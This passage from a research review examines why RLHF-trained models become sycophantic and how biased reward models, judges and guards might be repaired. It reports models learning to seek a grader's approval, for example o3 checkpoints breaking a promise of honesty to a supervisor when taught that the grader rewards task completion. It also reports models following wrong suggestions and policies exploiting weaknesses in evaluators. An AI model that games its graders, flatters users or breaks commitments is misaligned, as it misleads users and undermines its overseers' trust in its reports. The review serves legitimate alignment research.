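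The simplest explanation of the CHERRL results is that the policy learned a style. The bonus depended only on whether a feature was present, so the policy could earn it by attaching similar phrases to every answer. Wang and colleagues' policies also seem to have learned standard phrases, but those phrases addressed the rubric. That is at least consistent with an aim of satisfying the grader.

A habit of following suggestions can develop even when the evaluator has no bias at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the covariance rule also holds for a single training step:

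change in the trait's average level = covariance(trait, new probability / old probability)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait can spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't contribute to it. In a small simulation that rewarded only quality, a trait that tended to occur with quality also became more common.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. To check that the model was following the suggestions and not making its own mistakes, the researchers changed which wrong answer the prompt suggested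 and looked at whether the model's answer changed too.

For such a small model, following a hint that is usually right may be easier than learning arithmetic. A more capable model might learn to calculate instead. The example prompt also attributes the suggestion to "another person", so the model may have learned to trust hints in general rather than to please the user. Still, the experiment shows that removing an evaluator's bias toward agreement may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. As with reward models, agreement can increase a model's reward simply because users are usually right.

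*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can learn to aim for the grader's approval. The team fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy writes code the way it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than its users. To check the method, the team trained models to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority in a test on short coding tasks.

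The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little during training.

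In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A fixed style or habit wouldn't explain why the late version's behavior depended so heavily on what it had been taught about the grader.

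These tests involved code and honesty, not flattery, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task tested. They note that a model might reason about graders when writing code but, in ordinary conversation, rely on rough rules about what satisfies users. Models also sometimes recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test, which could distort the results.

More diverse training may favor reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants, over tricks that work on only some tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, argues this with a toy mathematical model. Suppose that each rewarded update multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.1, and that 100 updates are spread evenly across ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is rewarded 10 times, which multiplies its odds by about 2.6. Reward-seeking, if it succeeds on every kind, is rewarded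 all 100 times, which multiplies its odds by almost 14,000. It could overtake the trick even if it was much rarer at the start.

This suggests that using a variety of evaluators might discourage a simple flattering style but encourage reward-seeking, though nobody seems to have tested it. If many evaluators reward the same claim or compliment, a fixed style works on all of them, and the policy gains little from identifying the grader. It gains more from identifying the grader and adapting to it if each evaluator has its own weakness, because no single phrase then works on all of them.

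Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to find out which of the three a flattering model has learned. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward compliments and users dislike them, and a second copy would learn the reverse. If the model had learned only a style, both copies would compliment users equally often. If it sought the grader's approval, the first copy would compliment them more often than the second. More compliments from the second copy would suggest that the model was trying to please users. To detect a habit of agreeing, researchers would also have to vary the user's opinion while keeping the model's beliefs about the grader fixed.

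## Whether the bias can be removed without losing deserved praise and agreement

Researchers have tried to reduce bias in learned evaluators by changing their training data, their internal states, the reward formula and judges' instructions. Several of these fixes reduce bias with little measured harm. The simplest fixes work less well on sycophancy, because a reply that agrees with the user is often correct. The more promising fixes penalize agreement only when the user is wrong, or only when the user's opinion has changed the reply. No published study appears to have tested a fix for compliments alone.

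### Training on pairs in which the agreeable reply loses

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so developers can add pairs that contradict its bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to write the feature into the rejected reply, leaving the chosen reply unchanged and still labeled as better. They then trained four existing reward models further on the new pairs, using 500 pairs for sycophancy and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other four features.

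Averaged over the five features, the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between their skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

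That rise could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 19. But a rise is not surprising, because on average these reward models had no excess preference for sycophantic replies to remove. This agrees with the warranted-warmth view when human taste is the standard.

The new pairs also had agreeable language only in the worse reply, which could teach the reward model to penalize deserved agreement. Suppose the chosen reply deserves a score of 2 and the rejected one deserves 1. With those scores, the reward model gives the chosen reply a 73% chance of winning. It can raise this to 88% by subtracting a point from any agreeable reply, without judging substance any better. An agreeable reply that deserves a 2 would then score 1, the same as a blunt reply that deserves a 1.

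Training on balanced pairs should reduce the bias without penalizing deserved praise and agreement. In some pairs, both replies would contain the same compliment, and in others the better reply would correctly agree with the user. Karne's work on guards supports this approach: most false alarms disappeared once the harmless training requests used the same indirect wording as the harmful ones. The method should therefore carry over to guards, and *Toward robust LLM-based judges* reports that one-sided pairs reduced biases in judges as well as reward models. But the training requires access to the model's weights, which a developer who rents a commercial judge doesn't have.

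### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edited reward models without retraining them, by changing the hidden state, h, from which a reward model computes its score. They took the average difference between the hidden states for replies with and without a feature, such as a hedge, and scaled it to length 1, which gave a direction, p. Then they removed the part of every hidden state that lay along it:

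new h = h − (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the hidden state h extends in the direction of p. If p points along the first of two axes and h is (3, 4), the new h is (0, 4). The second number is unchanged, but the score can no longer depend on the first.

The edit worked well for hedging. Before it, hedging the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points; afterward, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%.

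Training a reward model to penalize flattery could make it prefer a curt wrong answer to a warm correct one. Something similar happened with length. Developers had trained the four newer models on data chosen to stop them from favoring long replies, and the models ended up penalizing length, sometimes preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Removing the length direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56% to 76%, with almost no change on short ones. Fein and colleagues accepted that long and short replies might score differently, as long as length alone didn't make a wrong answer win, and the same aim would be sensible for warmth.

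The edit failed for sycophancy. The table averages the results over four sets of questions, weighting each set equally. The middle column covers questions that the reward model answered correctly without help, and the last column covers those it got wrong, where following a correct suggestion is useful.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion, before and after | Follows a correct suggestion, before and after |
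|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |

After the edit, every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. On mathematics questions, the AllenAI model followed correct suggestions less often (28%, down from 96%) and wrong ones more often (89%, up from 76%).

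The researchers had found the direction by comparing replies that agreed with the user's suggestion to replies that didn't, whether or not the suggestion was right. They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as signals the reward model needs. Removing that direction therefore removes right and wrong agreement together. The warranted-warmth view predicts this loss when a repair doesn't distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. The results also give some support to the separate-cues view, because hedging and sycophancy responded so differently to the same method in the same models.

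A reward model's bias toward compliments might be easier to remove than its bias toward agreement. Adding a compliment, like adding a hedge, leaves the answer intact, so the model may represent the compliment separately from the answer's correctness. Editing out that representation would still remove any credit for praise that the user had earned. Similar edits are possible in guards and judges with open weights, because Karne and, in a separate study, Xu and colleagues changed such models' verdicts by shifting their hidden states. Neither study tested this as a lasting repair.

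### Penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest correction that stops training from making the language model more sycophantic.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average over its correcting replies. If training reaches its ideal endpoint, then:

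odds of agreement after training = odds before training × m₁ / m₀

Subtracting λ points from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies m₁ by e^(−β × λ). To keep the odds where they started, this factor has to cancel m₁ / m₀, which gives:

λ = (1 / β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, where agreeing replies always score 1 and a few corrections score 3, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1.95 at β = 1, so λ is 0.33. At β = 2, no penalty is needed.

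The paper proves that this policy is the closest to the result of ordinary training among those that agree with the false belief no more than the starting model does. Every agreeing reply gets the same penalty, so a clear one keeps its advantage over a muddled one. The penalty doesn't apply when the user is right, so it leaves deserved agreement unchanged.

In practice, someone has to know that the user's belief is false, and a detector has to recognize agreement. The paper warns that users often imply their views, that soft endorsement can look like neutrality, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A separate penalty for each prompt would also be resource-intensive, so the paper proposes a single penalty for all false beliefs. This holds sycophancy steady on average but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others.

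The penalty also prevents only the increase in sycophancy from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before that training, and the penalty would not remove it. The paper that analyzes the penalty does so only in theory, although it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

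### Changing the weights in a rubric

A rubric-based reward gives each behavior its own weight, so a developer can see an unwanted incentive and change it. When Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted reward for Gemma 3 rewarded sycophancy, they could correct that weight alone. They tried increasingly strong penalties for sycophancy on three models. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set of candidates, then trained the model to imitate the selected replies.

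To test the result, the researchers asked each model to rate a text out of five after the user claimed to like or dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to arguments, which were not in the training data. Some difference remained even under strong penalties. They attribute part of it to imprecise grading, since a penalty favors the more sycophantic of two replies whenever the grader mistakenly gives it the lower sycophancy score.

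This penalty should spare much of the agreement that users deserve. The grader counts only changes that the user's opinion caused, so praise the model would have given anyway doesn't count as sycophancy. The rubric also scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so a developer can discourage one without rewarding the other. However, the difference in ratings doesn't measure whether deserved praise survived, because a model that gave every poem a 3 would have no difference. A fuller test would check that good poems still received higher ratings than bad ones.

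Gaebler and colleagues also tried restricting the signs of the weights, so that the preference data could determine how much each behavior mattered but could not turn an undesirable behavior into a rewarded one. The results were similar. For Gemma 3, this restriction rules out a reward for sycophancy, but it may leave the weight at zero, so that sycophancy isn't penalized either.

The method suits LLM judges that already grade by criteria, but a conventional reward model or guard has no separate weight for sycophancy that a developer could change. The three models also started with different incentives under the same constitution, as the separate-cues view would predict, so a penalty that works for one may be too weak or unnecessary for another.

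### Better instructions and more judges

For an LLM judge, the easiest fix is a new prompt. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou and colleagues found that a short prompt to grade only the harmful content of a reply reduced how often the most misleading addition flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict, from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included a general instruction to grade content and not tone, which wasn't enough.

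That experiment concerned safety verdicts, where a pleasant tone should never matter. *OPD Before RL* provides similar evidence for self-praise, since an instruction to give no credit for a reply's claims about itself roughly halved one policy's average score. But grading only content would work poorly for a reply to somebody whose dog has died, because kindness is part of what makes that reply good. A judge could instead score accuracy and suitable tone separately, so that a reply gets credit for warmth when it is appropriate but can't use it to make up for an error.

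Guards that accept a written policy could receive the same instruction, but a reward model that returns only a number usually has no input for instructions.

Developers can also combine several judges, which helps if the judges have different weaknesses. Suppose a compliment misleads one judge 20% of the time and each of two others 2% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote would then be wrong about 0.8% of the time. The benefit disappears if the compliment misleads all three on the same replies.

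Real panels fall between these cases. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the addition that often misled GPT-4o-mini changed at most 3.5% of the correct verdicts by the three other chat models, so a vote among the four would have prevented most of the errors. But asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority only lowered its flip rate to 18.2%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's panel reduced the effect of an added apology but did not remove it.

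A panel would probably reduce the bias least when a reply validates the user's opinions. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested came from different companies, but all strongly preferred the agreeable reply. The reward models in that study did not, so adding reward models to such a panel might help more than adding another judge. Large gains from a panel would suggest that its members respond to separate cues, while small gains would suggest a common cause or a preference that everyone considers justified.

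### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each training step, they left a random share of each prompt's criteria out of the reward. They dropped the same criteria for every reply to a prompt, so the scores stayed comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on separate benchmarks with full rubrics.

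Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, with little or no loss on the reward used in training. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it.

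The paper's mathematics suggests this is because dropout mainly adds noise. Averaged over many steps, it reduces every reply's lead over its rivals by the same proportion, so the same replies still earn the most. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, and one reply leads by 4 points on a single criterion while another leads by 1 point on each of four. Both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The noisier reward should make tricks that satisfy one criterion slower to learn, although Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

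A compliment could also satisfy two similar criteria, such as "engaging" and "supportive". If each is dropped independently half the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together reduces that to 50%. In the experiments, this change gave further gains in both subjects at every model size.

The shortcuts in these experiments were mostly templates, such as repeated headers and placeholder lists, rather than flattery. If a compliment made the judge more generous on every criterion, it would raise the score whichever criteria remained, and dropout would do little. Dropout also could not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise, and it needs an evaluator with many separate criteria, which most reward models and guards lack.

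### Whether a repair survives further training

A repaired evaluator can pass its tests and still train a worse model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

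The length penalty probably made the policy more confident because hedges take up space and reward models tend to score confidence highly. A penalty on flattery could likewise replace one bias with another, perhaps by encouraging self-praise or quiet agreement, though nobody seems to have tested this. The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, even though length and sycophancy can be related. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

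Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't use any score on a fixed set of replies to reliably tell a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it, even if the test includes each reply's true quality. In their example, a repaired reward model always gets the same test results, but the repair succeeds or fails depending on which model a developer trains with it, because a fixed test can't show which replies training will make common.

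Most of the repairs described here were not tested by training a policy against them, which limits the conclusions they support. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured theirs on fixed pairs, and Gaebler and colleagues selected replies from fixed sets, so neither test let a policy search for new weaknesses. No policy was trained against the content-only prompt either. Direction removal has slightly stronger evidence in the case of length. When Fein and colleagues used the edited reward models to choose the best of 64 replies, average accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

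They recommend testing a repair with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, on at least two starting models from different families, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. For a repair aimed at pleasing text, developers would also need to measure compliments and self-praise. Their tests should include prompts from users who are right or have done good work, to check that the trained model's replies still contain the agreement or praise those users deserve.
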